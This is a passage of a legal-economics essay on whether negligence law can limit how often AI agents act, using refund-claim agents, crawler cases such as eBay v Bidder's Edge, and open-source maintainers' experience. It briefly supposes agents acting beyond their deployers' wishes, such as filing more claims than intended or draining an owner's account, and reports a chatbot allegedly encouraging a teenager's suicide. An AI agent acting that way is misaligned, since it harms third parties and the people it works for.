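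Limiting each firm's claims would also not limit the total, an objection Shavell credits to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Suppose ten refund firms share a market where the right total is 7,000 claims a day, so courts limit each firm to 700. At that total, customers will pay $3 a claim and checking a claim costs $1, so each firm makes a profit of $1,400 a day. The profit attracts new firms, which also check their claims properly and stay within 700 each. They keep entering until the total reaches 9,000 and the price falls to $1. There are then thirteen firms, and a court would find none of them negligent.

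To prevent this, the standard would have to apply to the whole industry, which a lawsuit between one merchant and one firm can hardly achieve. The problem seems worse for agents than for most businesses, because a new refund firm needs little more than an account with a developer, while a trucking company, for example, needs trucks. A single owner could set up several refund firms.

### Proving that an excess claim did the harm

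Even if a court resolves these problems and rules that filing more than 7,000 claims a day is a breach of duty, a merchant who received a wrong claim must still prove that the breach caused the loss. In civil cases, this generally means showing that it was more likely than not the cause. Of the 9,000 claims, 2,000 were excessive. If all claims are equally likely to be wrong, the chance that this merchant's loss came from one of the 2,000 is 2,000/9,000, or 22%, so the merchant loses.

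Every other merchant does too. One claim in twenty-five is wrong, so 360 merchants a day have a case, and each has the same 22% chance of having received an excess claim. On average, the firm's overfiling causes about 80 of those 360 losses, but it pays for none of them.

For the chance to pass one half, the firm would have to file more than twice the reasonable number. With l as the residual harm per claim and c as the cost of the check, the formulas from the previous section give the share of excess claims as

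l/(10 − c).

With c = 1, this is above one half only if l is above $4.50, which is also the point beyond which a ban on refund agents would be better than negligence. So in this example, the ordinary standard of proof would let merchants recover only if the firm's claims did more harm than good in total.

A court could get around the problem in two ways. The log records when the agent filed each claim, so the court could treat the first 7,000 each day as reasonable and the rest as excessive. A merchant who received the 7,500th could then show that the agent would not have sent it under the limit (unless it would have sent it the next morning). This cutoff is rather arbitrary, because the 7,500th claim is no more likely to be wrong than the first. The court could instead use the proportional awards that Herbosch borrows from medical malpractice. Each of the 360 merchants would then recover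 22% of a $50 loss, or about $11.

Either way, the firm pays about $4,000 a day if it files 9,000 claims, which is $2 for each claim over the limit. The firm gains less than $2 from each of those claims after paying for the check, so it stops at 7,000.

Both methods also work if the court sets the limit too low. If the limit were 6,000, the firm would still file 7,000 claims and pay damages on the last thousand, because each of those is worth more than $2 to it. If the court set the limit at 8,000, the firm would file 8,000. A court that isn't sure of the right number should therefore guess low. The lowest possible limit is zero, which is the same as strict liability, so a court that guessed as low as possible would have abandoned negligence.

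### Rate limits as precautions

A merchant's lawyer might argue that the firm was careless to run its agent without a rate limit, rather than focus on the number of claims. This sounds much more like an ordinary negligence case, because the setting was available, it cost nothing to switch on, and someone at the firm chose not to use it. Dari Mattiacci's account does not rule out this argument, since a missing limit counts as a lack of care once a court is willing to consider it.

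But the change of wording doesn't help much when a firm steadily files 9,000 claims a day. The court still has to say what the limit should have been, and 7,000 is no easier to justify as a limit than as a number of claims. The causation problem also returns, because a limit of 7,000 would have stopped only 22% of the claims. The limit also costs the firm whatever it would have earned from the blocked claims.

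The argument is much stronger when an agent runs out of control. Suppose the firm never needs to file more than 10,000 claims in a day, but about once in a thousand days a fault makes the agent send the same claims repeatedly, 120,000 in all, and each repeat costs a merchant $1 to reject. A rate limit of 20,000 would block 100,000 of them. That prevents $100,000 of harm each time, or $100 a day on average, and costs the firm practically nothing. The limit would also have stopped five out of every six claims sent that day, so a merchant who received one can show that the limit would more likely than not have stopped it. The court doesn't need to know the right number of claims, only that it is far below 120,000. This fits Shavell's prediction well. The same reasoning covers a purchasing agent that empties its owner's account because it has no spending cap, though there the loss falls mainly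 on the deployer.

An approval threshold is different because it applies to particular claims. Suppose the agent logged a 60% chance that a claim was valid, and the firm let it file the claim without human review. The merchant can argue that a person should have reviewed this claim, and causation then depends only on whether that person would have stopped it. Courts routinely answer such questions. A threshold also reduces the number of claims, because a reviewer will reject some and the firm won't bother to send others for review. This is probably the most promising way for negligence to affect volume. A threshold based on doubt would catch a good part of the excess if the extra claims are the more doubtful ones, but if every claim were equally doubtful, as in the refund numbers, it would catch either all the claims or none.

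Courts could also adopt general rules. Gilles, as Dari Mattiacci quotes the article, thought that courts could control many activity levels through rules about whether particular activities are reasonable and about "their timing, place and extent". Gilles expected courts to use such rules more where evaluating precautions case by case is expensive. For refund agents, a court might say that nobody may file twice for the same parcel, or file again before the merchant has replied. Rules like these would prevent the most obviously wasteful claims without requiring anyone to work out the best total. (Legislatures can go further and fix a number outright.)

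### The decision to act at all

Courts have been more willing to ask whether someone should have acted at all than how often. In *Bolton v Stone*, which the House of Lords decided in 1951, a ball hit out of a cricket ground had struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid said, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that a club should not play on a ground if it can't do so without creating a substantial risk. The remark didn't decide the case, because the Lords thought the risk was very small and the club won. But it shows that a senior judge saw no difficulty in treating the decision to play as possible negligence.

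*Lance v Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision about a diet drug, is stronger support. The court described a drug company's duty as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to keeping the drug off the market or withdrawing it. According to the passages in Ramakrishnan's article, a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Dari Mattiacci mentions an 1871 New York case in which a train killed a man who had gone onto the track to save a child. The jury considered whether going onto the track, which looks like an activity, was careless. It decided that it wasn't, though an early commentator thought the answer would have been different if the man had been saving a kitten.

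These were all yes-or-no decisions. Nobody had to decide how many matches the club could play in a season, or how many packets a company could sell of a drug that helps some patients and hurts others.

In 2026 two law professors disagreed about whether negligence law can cover a similar yes-or-no decision, whether to release a risky AI model. Gabriel Weil thinks it can't and favours strict liability. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the advantages of an SUV over a lighter car justified the extra danger to other people. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow with AI developers, checking whether they followed established safety practices and not whether they should have built such a system at all. Ramakrishnan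 quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil goes further, arguing that negligence "has no purchase" on failures that come from behavior current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court can't name any reasonable precaution the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that the precaution is to withhold the model. One can call the release too much activity or too little care, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural, if anything. The label shouldn't matter anyway, given *Lance v Wyeth* and Lord Reid's remark. The second Restatement of Torts also treats a risk as unreasonable when it outweighs the social utility of the conduct or of the way it is done. Ramakrishnan thinks judges keep the scenic detour from juries partly because social norms accept the ordinary risks of driving. No such norm covers a company that releases a system knowing it might do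 serious harm in ways nobody can foresee.

Juries are unlikely to distinguish between care levels and activity levels on their own. Under California's standard instruction, they consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The instruction doesn't mention either level. Ramakrishnan adds that no AI developer seems to have answered a lawsuit over dangerous model behavior by saying that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him.

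This last piece of evidence is quite weak, because a defendant that can point to its safety testing has little reason to tell a jury that its product was uncontrollable, whatever the law says about activity levels. On the doctrine, Ramakrishnan seems right that a court could find a release negligent. But Weil is mostly predicting what courts will do, and some of Ramakrishnan's footnotes support the prediction. The third Restatement suggests that when a plaintiff complains only that a company makes a product at all, a court may properly rule that the company owed no duty because of wider social concerns. The test in *Lance v Wyeth* is also very hard for a plaintiff to meet. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an extreme case, and a model that helps millions of users and occasionally does something terrible would probably not be judged that harmful.

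### Release and volume

The merchants wouldn't gain much even if Ramakrishnan were right about release. A court that asks whether a developer should have released a model compares the total benefit with the total harm. The refund firm passes that test, since even at 9,000 claims a day it gains more than twice what the merchants lose. Only the last 2,000 claims do more harm than good, and the court has to examine them separately to see that.

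The argument from social norms also applies differently to a deployer. Asking a shop for a refund it owes you is ordinary, and most people would see nothing wrong with asking for every refund you are owed. In this respect the deployer is more like the truck driver than like a company that releases an unpredictable system. Norms might change if automated claims swamped merchants, but a court that follows norms would have to wait for that change.

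A plaintiff may also struggle to identify a decision about how often the agent should act. Releasing a model is a single decision, usually with meetings and test results behind it, but perhaps nobody at the refund firm decided to file 9,000 claims a day. The number depends on how many customers signed up, how many of their parcels were late and how doubtful a claim the agent would send. Only the last involves choices about particular claims, and those choices are recorded in the log. A merchant suing in negligence would therefore do better to look for a doubtful claim that nobody reviewed than to argue about the daily total.

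## What changes when the actor is software

Most of the argument so far would apply equally to a refund firm that employed clerks, because careful clerks can also file too many claims. Replacing the clerks with an AI agent changes how many claims the firm wants to file and how much of the resulting harm it must pay for under a negligence rule.

### Acts that cost almost nothing

Suppose a clerk costs $6 a claim, including the check, and makes mistakes as often as the agent does. As in the earlier example, the first claim is worth $10 to the firm, and the value of a further claim falls by $1 with each thousand filed. Under negligence, the firm files 4,000 claims a day using clerks, when 2,000 would be best, and 9,000 using an agent that costs $1 a claim, when 7,000 would be best. Wages used to limit the number of claims, although that was not their purpose.

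Negligence wastes $2,000 a day in both cases, because the cost of filing doesn't appear in the loss formula, l²/2k. That is 8% of the attainable welfare with the agent, but all of it with clerks. Scale doesn't raise the share, because the loss and the welfare grow together. So if agents make negligence a worse rule, neither low cost nor scale is enough to explain why.

Under negligence, cheaper checks can lower total welfare if they make it profitable to file a large group of claims that are worth very little. The formula assumes that the value of claims falls steadily, but customers might also have 50,000 tiny claims a day, such as shipping overcharges of $2.50, each earning the firm a 50-cent commission. While a check costs $1, the firm ignores them. If the price falls to 10 cents, the firm files them all and gains 40 cents on each, while the merchants lose $2 on each. The firm now files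 59,900 claims a day in total, and daily welfare goes from a gain of $22,500 to a loss of about $51,000, which is worse than if refund agents didn't exist. The best outcome would be 7,900 claims and a gain of about $31,200. Each claim does the same harm as before, but that harm is now large compared with what most of the claims are worth.

This result depends on the merchants' costs staying the same. If merchants also used software, and a wrong claim cost them $5 instead of $50, the residual harm would be 20 cents a claim. The tiny claims would then be worth filing, and the waste under negligence would be only about $20 a day. The result therefore depends on whether software lowers costs for those who receive the acts as well as for those who perform them.

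### What cheap reports did to curl

Open-source software offers some evidence, because its maintainers receive bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. From 2019 the project paid bounties for reports of security vulnerabilities. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on how such projects are restricting outside contributions, reports that curl confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the scheme and paid out more than $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from over 15% in the early years to under 5% from 2025. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blamed a surge of worthless AI-generated reports.

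To someone sending in a report, a 5% chance of a $1,150 bounty is worth about $58, which hardly pays for a day of expert work. But if a model can write the report for a dollar, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the bounty covers the cost.

Stenberg first tried to make people more careful. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, he made reporters declare any use of AI on a form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* describes how seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. At the end of that month, the project stopped paying bounties.

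The reports kept coming, but their quality improved. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes large numbers of accurate, well-written reports, some of them duplicates because several people run the same tools. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) records about ten new reports a day for several days that month. At three hours each, assessing them would take thirty hours of work a day.

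Demanding more care from the senders would not have solved this problem. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) explains that the project can't disregard reports made with AI, because they are typically correct and some describe real vulnerabilities. In November a single automated email from a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which the service itself rated low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. The project had signed up for the scans, and Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found the same flaws anyway (*curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Accurate reports also bring an unpriced benefit to everyone who uses curl, so it is hard to know whether there were too many of them. The worthless reports of 2025 are a clearer case of excess, but they were also carelessly prepared.

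The recipients' most direct response was to limit the number of contributions. In October curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a time, whether or not the contributor uses AI. GitHub, which hosts the code for curl and many other projects, has let maintainers cap each user's open pull requests since June 2026. Of 221 projects on a tracker that Chiang cites, only 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the rest accept AI help on conditions such as disclosure or human review.

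Reducing the work of handling each submission also helped for a while. At the start of the year, pull requests caused curl no trouble because nobody had to look at one until it had passed about 200 automatic tests. By October there were many more pull requests, and a change could pass the tests even if its contributor didn't understand it.

Stenberg's experience is only one project's, but a Linux Foundation survey points the same way. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the survey's findings that AI-generated contributions hit the largest projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Merchants are in a weaker position than maintainers in one respect, because they can't refuse repeated refunds that they owe the way a project can refuse repeated pull requests.

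### Lapses as a hidden charge

Negligence liability may limit human activity more than the standard model suggests. The model assumes that people who try to take due care always succeed, but they sometimes forget or look away. The law professor Mark Grady argues that courts generally hold them liable for these lapses.

*Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (Grady, 1994) separates the precautions the law requires from how consistently people take them. Courts use the Hand formula to decide how good a precaution has to be and how often someone has to repeat it. They then usually penalise every miss, although even a reasonable person will miss occasionally. In a 1931 case, an amusement park relied on an employee to brake each roller coaster car before a curve. The employee missed one and the car left the track. The court called the miss negligence in itself, without asking how many thousands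 of cars the employee had braked correctly.

The more someone acts, the more often such misses occur. Grady cites an estimate that drivers make an error every two miles and have a collision every 61,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year can expect a collision about every six years, and someone who drives 20,000 about every three. Fennell's *Accidents and Aggregates* draws on Grady's work to argue that liability for lapses acts like a tax on the volume of an activity. Grady calls this liability a "pocket of strict liability" inside negligence.

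Suppose that clerks cost the refund firm $1 a claim, the same as the agent, and also get one claim in twenty-five wrong. Three-quarters of their errors happen because a clerk skips or misreads something, and the rest because the records are wrong. If courts treat every such lapse by a clerk as negligence and hold the firm liable for it, the firm pays $1.50 of the $2 of expected harm per claim. It then files 7,500 claims a day, close to the best number, and the waste is only $125 a day. If the firm replaces the clerks with software that is wrong equally often but runs the full check every time, there are no lapses to sue over, so the firm files 9,000 claims a day. The merchants' uncompensated loss rises from $3,750 to $18,000 a day, even though accuracy hasn't changed.

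The charge on people is probably smaller than this, because juries are often lenient. Grady's *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) gives many examples of American courts letting juries forgive lapses, such as hitting a stopped car from behind or leaving a sponge inside a surgical patient. Grady calls the result a stochastic tax, meaning one that falls at random. If juries forgave half of the clerks' lapses, the charge would be 75 cents a claim and the firm would file 8,250.

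An agent built on a language model is less consistent than ordinary software. Like a tired clerk, it might misread a delivery date or skip a step it has performed correctly a thousand times. Such lapses would probably not bring the charge back if courts reason as Fennell expects. When a surgeon forgets a sponge, a court asks whether one more look would have been worth the trouble, and it always would have been. If a sponge-counting machine fails once in a million operations, the court asks instead whether it would have been worth buying a more accurate machine or paying someone to watch this one all day, and the answer may well be no.

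The refund agent resembles the machine in this respect. Rechecking a claim might cost very little, but the firm doesn't know in advance which claims need it, so it would have to pay to recheck all 9,000. A court would therefore judge the firm's whole system of checks. If the system is good enough, a single slip by the agent doesn't make the firm negligent, unless the law treats the agent's slips like those of an employee.

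Unpredictability makes less difference here than one might expect. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, argues that agents are hard to predict partly because developers choose performance over interpretability, so courts should be slower to excuse developers on the ground that an injury was unforeseeable. That could help people whom an agent physically injures. But the refund firm doesn't need that excuse, because it avoids liability by having taken due care, even though it knows that one claim in twenty-five will be wrong.

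People who work around the agent can still lapse. For example, whoever updates the list of merchants' refund policies may forget to do so. But the list needs the same number of updates whether the agent files 7,000 claims or 70,000, so the risk of forgetting one adds no liability charge to an extra claim. A human reviewer who approves claims one at a time does restore the charge, but that gives the firm a reason to remove the reviewer. Fennell discusses a similar worry, that firms will choose machines over people to escape liability even where people would be safer. She proposes making firms strictly liable for the errors of automated processes and keeping negligence for human acts.

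### Who decides how often the agent acts

In Shavell's model, the motorist who would be liable for an accident also decides whether to take the trip. The deployer of an AI agent often doesn't decide on each act. It might tell the agent to recover whatever a customer is owed, and let the agent decide how many claims to file and how often to chase a merchant who doesn't reply. The agent has no money to lose, so a liability rule can affect these choices only by giving the deployer a reason to change the agent's budget, permissions or prompt.

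Some of these controls are much better than others. Suppose the refund firm becomes strictly liable, wants to cut its claims from 9,000 a day to 7,000, and sets a daily cap. If claims come up in random order, the cap blocks valuable ones as often as nearly worthless ones. Daily welfare would be $17,500, less than the $22,500 under negligence with no cap. The firm would do better to instruct the agent to file only the 7,000 claims worth more than $3, which covers the $1 check and $2 of expected damages.

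This works only if the agent can estimate what each act is worth and reliably follows the instruction. The value is easy to estimate when the firm earns a fixed commission on a known refund, but much harder for a fourth reminder to a merchant who hasn't answered the first three. How reliably agents follow such instructions is an empirical question. Abungu notes that agents have some discretion by design, which makes them hard to predict.

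An agent might also act more often than its deployer wants. Suppose the refund agent files 10,000 claims a day when 9,000 would be most profitable, because it was prompted not to miss anything. The extra thousand claims cost the firm a net $500 a day and the merchants $2,000. If better controls cost $1,000 a day, a firm that pays for none of the merchants' losses won't buy them, although they would save the firm and the merchants a combined $2,500. A strictly liable firm would buy them. Under negligence, the firm has a reason to buy them only if it expects a court to treat their absence as careless, as a court might with a missing rate limit.

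### Staying small to avoid a precaution

All of this suggests that agents will act too often, but a negligence rule can also lead to too few acts. The refund firm, for example, stopped at 6,000 claims a day to avoid renting a fraud-detection tool. David Gilo and Ehud Guttel developed the general argument in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*. They imagine a factory that can prevent all harm from its smoke by raising its smokestack, which costs $120 regardless of how much the factory produces.

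| Output | Profit before any precaution | Harm without the taller smokestack | Does due care require it? | Factory's gain | Net social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,000 | $110 | No | $1,000 | $890 |
| High | $1,100 | $130 | Yes | $980 | $980 |

The factory keeps its output low because growing would earn it an extra $100 but require it to spend $120 on a taller smokestack. Society would prefer high output with the taller smokestack. The problem arises only if the precaution's cost doesn't grow in step with output and the profit from growing is smaller than that cost.

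According to Abraham's *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity* (2009), Gilo and Guttel would hold injurers liable for skipping a precaution, even one that isn't cost-justified, if the threat of liability would remove their reason to stay small. A factory that had to pay for the $110 of harm it causes at low output would earn only $890, so it would choose high output and build the smokestack.

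In response, Abraham praises the two authors for noticing a possibility that earlier writers had missed. Grady (2009), in *Another Theory of Insufficient Activity Levels*, agrees that insufficient activity is central to negligence law but disagrees about how it arises. Another possible cause of insufficient activity is liability for lapses. Fennell cites Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat's observation that this liability discourages people from activities prone to lapses, even when those activities benefit others.

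For successful agents, the profit from growing will often be too large for Gilo and Guttel's problem to arise. If ten times as many refund claims were worth filing, the firm would gain nearly $350,000 a day by growing past 6,000 claims, so it wouldn't stay small to avoid paying for a $6,000 tool.

But a deployer might be able to grow without renting the tool, by splitting its agents among several small companies. If, as before, courts require the tool only above 6,000 claims a day, the owner of the original refund firm could set up two companies that file 4,500 each. Neither would need the tool. Together they would earn $40,500 a day, minus the cost of running a second company, while a single company could earn at most $36,000. Setting up a second refund company is cheap compared with dividing a factory in two.

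After the split, the problem is too many claims rather than too few. The two companies file 9,000 claims without the tool, and daily welfare is at most $22,500, compared with $24,000 when the firm stayed small and $26,000 at best. The damage is worse at a larger scale. An owner with 90,000 claims a day could divide them among fifteen companies to save the $6,000 rent, and would come out ahead if each of the fourteen extra companies cost less than about $430 a day. The merchants would lose an extra $90,000 a day.

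A court that applied the Hand formula to the owner's whole business would require the tool. But a merchant sues one company over one claim, and for a company with 4,500 claims the tool costs $6,000 and prevents only $4,500 of harm. The merchant would have to persuade the court to add up the claims of all the companies that share an owner and an agent. That seems reasonable if one rented tool could serve them all, though courts normally start by treating each company as separate.

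Gilo and Guttel's remedy would remove the reason to split, because a company without the tool would have to pay for the harm its claims caused. The owner would then do best with one company that rents the tool. But a court would have to distinguish these companies from a genuinely small refund firm that has no prospect of growing and for which the tool would be a waste of money. Under strict liability it wouldn't need to, because the owner would pay for every wrong claim however many companies filed them, as long as each company had the money.

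## Small risks that add up over many acts

An AI agent that takes a million actions can do a lot of harm even if each action looks harmless. Aggregate risk is the risk of harm from all of an actor's acts combined, and it can build up in three ways. Each act may carry a small, independent risk, as each trip by a delivery van does. The acts may together overload a shared resource, as too many requests to a website do. Or the same mistake may recur in every act because the same software performs them all. A court that looks at only one act will miss more of the harm in some of these cases than in others.

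### Independent risks

If each act does harm with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of getting through n acts without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose the refund agent attaches the wrong customer's bank statement to one claim in 100,000. Someone who files 100 claims at that error rate has about a 0.1% chance of making this mistake at least once. Over a million claims, the chance is 99.995%, and the expected number of misdirected statements is ten. At 9,000 claims a day, the refund firm files its millionth claim in about sixteen weeks.

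Whether the firm harms those ten customers intentionally matters because courts award punitive damages more readily for intentional wrongs, which insurance often doesn't cover. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in its volume on physical and emotional harm, a person intends a result if they aim at it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. The second half of this test, read literally, covers the refund firm, but the commentary rejects that reading. A railroad can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and someone who commissions a skyscraper can predict that some workers will get hurt, but neither intends the injuries. The commentary suggests limiting the test to cases where the actor knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in one area.

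The law professor Kenneth Simons calls the railroad's kind of knowledge "statistical knowledge". His *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) argues that people who act with it are ordinarily less culpable than people who know that a particular act will hurt a particular person. Enlarging a justified activity makes harm to someone more certain, but it doesn't turn the activity into a knowing wrong. If it did, a courier company with 10,000 vans would intend its accidents, while the owner of a single van who drove the same way would not, and the company could get rid of its intent by splitting into 10,000 firms.

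The limit is slightly less clear-cut when an agent deals with the same people repeatedly. If one refund claim in twenty-five is wrong and the firm sends a merchant 100 of them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 98%. The firm knows who the merchant is, but not which claims are wrong. A court would probably still not find intent. The closest intentional tort for lost money is fraud, which requires the firm to know that a particular statement is false, or not to care whether it is true. A firm that checks every claim and has good reason to think each one valid doesn't meet that requirement.

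When risks are independent, judging the whole programme usually gives the same answer as judging one act. A check that isn't worth its cost on one claim isn't worth it on a million. The exception is a precaution with a one-off cost, like the fraud-detection tool, which is worth buying only if the firm files enough claims. A court that considered only what the firm could have done about one customer's statement might overlook such a precaution. Courts already judge a product's design across everything the maker sells, so they could judge an agent's safeguards across all its acts, though this wouldn't control the number of claims.

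### Harm that grows faster than the number of acts

In Shavell's basic model, harm is proportional to the number of acts. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Cumulative Harm, Products Liability and Bilateral Care*, study harm that grows faster than that, which they call cumulative harm. Their examples include painkillers, whose side effects become likelier and more severe at higher doses, and online tracking, which can erode privacy. When harm is cumulative, the best level of care depends on the number of acts, as it does with one-off precautions. For example, waiting a second between requests to a website may be enough care for a program running alone, but far too little when fifty others are sending requests too.

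A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and copies what it finds. Suppose n crawlers visiting a site slow it down enough to cost its owner n² dollars a day, and each crawler is worth $15 a day to the company that runs it.

| Crawlers | Total harm a day | Equal share for each | Harm added by the last one | Total benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $14 |
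| 8 | $64 | $8 | $15 | $56 |
| 10 | $100 | $10 | $19 | $50 |
| 15 | $225 | $15 | $29 | $0 |

The tenth crawler behaves just like the first, but it adds $19 of harm and is worth only $15. The best number of crawlers is seven or eight. A court that considered how much harm each crawler would do by itself would always put it at $1, and would find nobody careless however many crawlers there were.

Strict liability doesn't solve this either if each company pays an equal share. With ten crawlers, each company pays $10 and keeps $5, so more companies join in. They stop at fifteen, when the harm has used up the entire benefit. To keep the number at eight, each company would have to pay the $15 of harm that its own crawler adds to the other seven. The site's owner would then collect $120 for $64 of harm, and courts don't normally award nearly double the loss as compensation. (If one company ran all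 the crawlers, it would pay the whole n² and stop at the right number by itself.)

Daughety and Reinganum find a similar gap between average and marginal harm in product markets. When several firms' products do harm jointly and nobody can tell the products apart, Daughety and Reinganum favour a version of market-share liability, under which firms pay roughly in proportion to what they sell. But the firms in their model have market power and so tend to sell too little anyway, while crawlers face no similar restraint.

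### eBay and Intel

The best-known case about this sort of harm is *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), decided by the United States District Court, N.D. California. Bidder's Edge let people search many auction sites at once, and used a crawler to collect eBay's listings. Both sides agreed that the crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. Their estimates of its maximum share of the requests eBay received ranged from 1.11% to 1.53%. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge got around the blocks by routing its requests through other computers.

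eBay's main claim was trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. It put its losses at between $45,000 and $62,000 over ten months, by charging Bidder's Edge a proportional share of what the whole system cost to run. The judge found the calculation flawed, because eBay hadn't shown that the crawler raised its costs at all. eBay also compared the crawler to an army of 100,000 robots sent into a shop each day to check the prices. The judge replied that such robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and that nobody would see them.

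eBay won anyway. If Bidder's Edge could carry on, the judge reasoned, other companies would start crawling too, and together they could slow eBay's site or bring it down. The court therefore judged something even larger than the defendant's whole programme, namely what would happen if everyone in the business did the same. In the table, this amounts to stopping the first crawler because of the harm that the fifteenth would add.

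The district court also thought that even if eBay had allowed individual queries, Bidder's Edge exceeded that permission once it began "making repeated queries". On this view, repetition itself can make otherwise lawful acts wrongful, which is rarely true in negligence law.

The judge didn't have to work out how many queries would be reasonable, and admitted that the court was poorly placed to decide what balance would best serve the public. The order banned using automated queries to copy eBay's auction database without its written permission, so eBay could set the number itself. eBay already licensed a few sites to crawl, and had wanted Bidder's Edge to send a query only when a Bidder's Edge user ran a search. A right to exclude lets a court leave the limit to the owner when it doesn't know the best one, but eBay had no particular reason to count the benefit to bidders who might find the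 same item cheaper on another site.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of California, in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), made such claims harder to win. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent current employees six mass emails over 21 months criticising how the company treated its staff. Each went to as many as 35,000 addresses, for a total of at most 210,000 emails. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about that many messages in two days. Intel did not show that the emails slowed its computers or made them more expensive to run.

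The court held that unwanted messages are a trespass only if they damage or impair the system, or deprive the owner of its use for long enough to measure the loss. It explained the eBay decision as based on the threat that others would imitate the defendant, and found no sign that others would copy Hamidi. It also contrasted Hamidi with commercial spammers, including defendants in one case who allegedly sent 92 million messages in seven months.

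Intel's real loss was the time employees spent reading and discussing the emails and technicians spent trying to block them. If every recipient spent one minute on each message, Hamidi's six mailings would have used up as much as 3,500 hours of work. Adding up the mailings makes this loss easy to see, but it didn't help Intel, because the court held that employees' time is not part of the company's interest in its computers. A merchant's $50 loss on a wrong refund claim is also staff time, so merchants in California probably could not recover it as a trespass unless the claims also clogged their systems.

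### The load from AI crawlers

Crawlers that collect material for AI models now put far more strain on some sites than Bidder's Edge put on eBay. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that demand for its content has grown since the start of 2024, especially for its 144 million images, videos and other files (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). The bandwidth used to download such files rose by 50% between January 2024 and April 2025, mostly because of scraper bots, according to The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025).

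Bots strain Wikimedia's servers more than their share of page views suggests. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025), citing Wikimedia's analysis, reports that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People usually request pages that many others have just read, so a nearby server already has a copy. Bots also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centres must supply. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* adds that crawlers also visit places outside the encyclopedia, such as Wikimedia's bug tracker. The harm therefore depends on both how many pages a crawler requests and which ones, and choosing them is a matter of care.

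A load like this would be much easier to present as an impairment than Hamidi's emails. But the figures combine many crawlers, and a site has to sue particular companies, each of which can point out that its own share is small. Suing is also expensive, and Techdirt notes that lawsuits are not a practical option for many open-source projects in the same position. So although the prediction that persuaded the court in eBay's case has come true for these sites, the law is of little use to them.

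A larger company can afford to sue. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic, alleging more than 100,000 attempts to access Reddit's data since the previous July (Claims Journal, 2025). Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims. The alleged total averages about 300 attempts a day, compared with 100,000 a day in eBay's case, so Reddit would struggle to show impairment from the count alone. Reddit's claims include breach of its user agreement and trespass to chattels. A federal court held that copyright law did not displace the trespass claim and sent the case back to a state court (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit Inc v Anthropic PBC*, 2026). The two companies argued the copyright point again there on 12 August 2026 (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026).

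### When each user sends the agent

When an agent shops for people, it is harder to say whose acts a court should add up. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's site while the case went on.

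The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the ruling depended heavily on technical details. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, and only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or a company whose own servers contact the site. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

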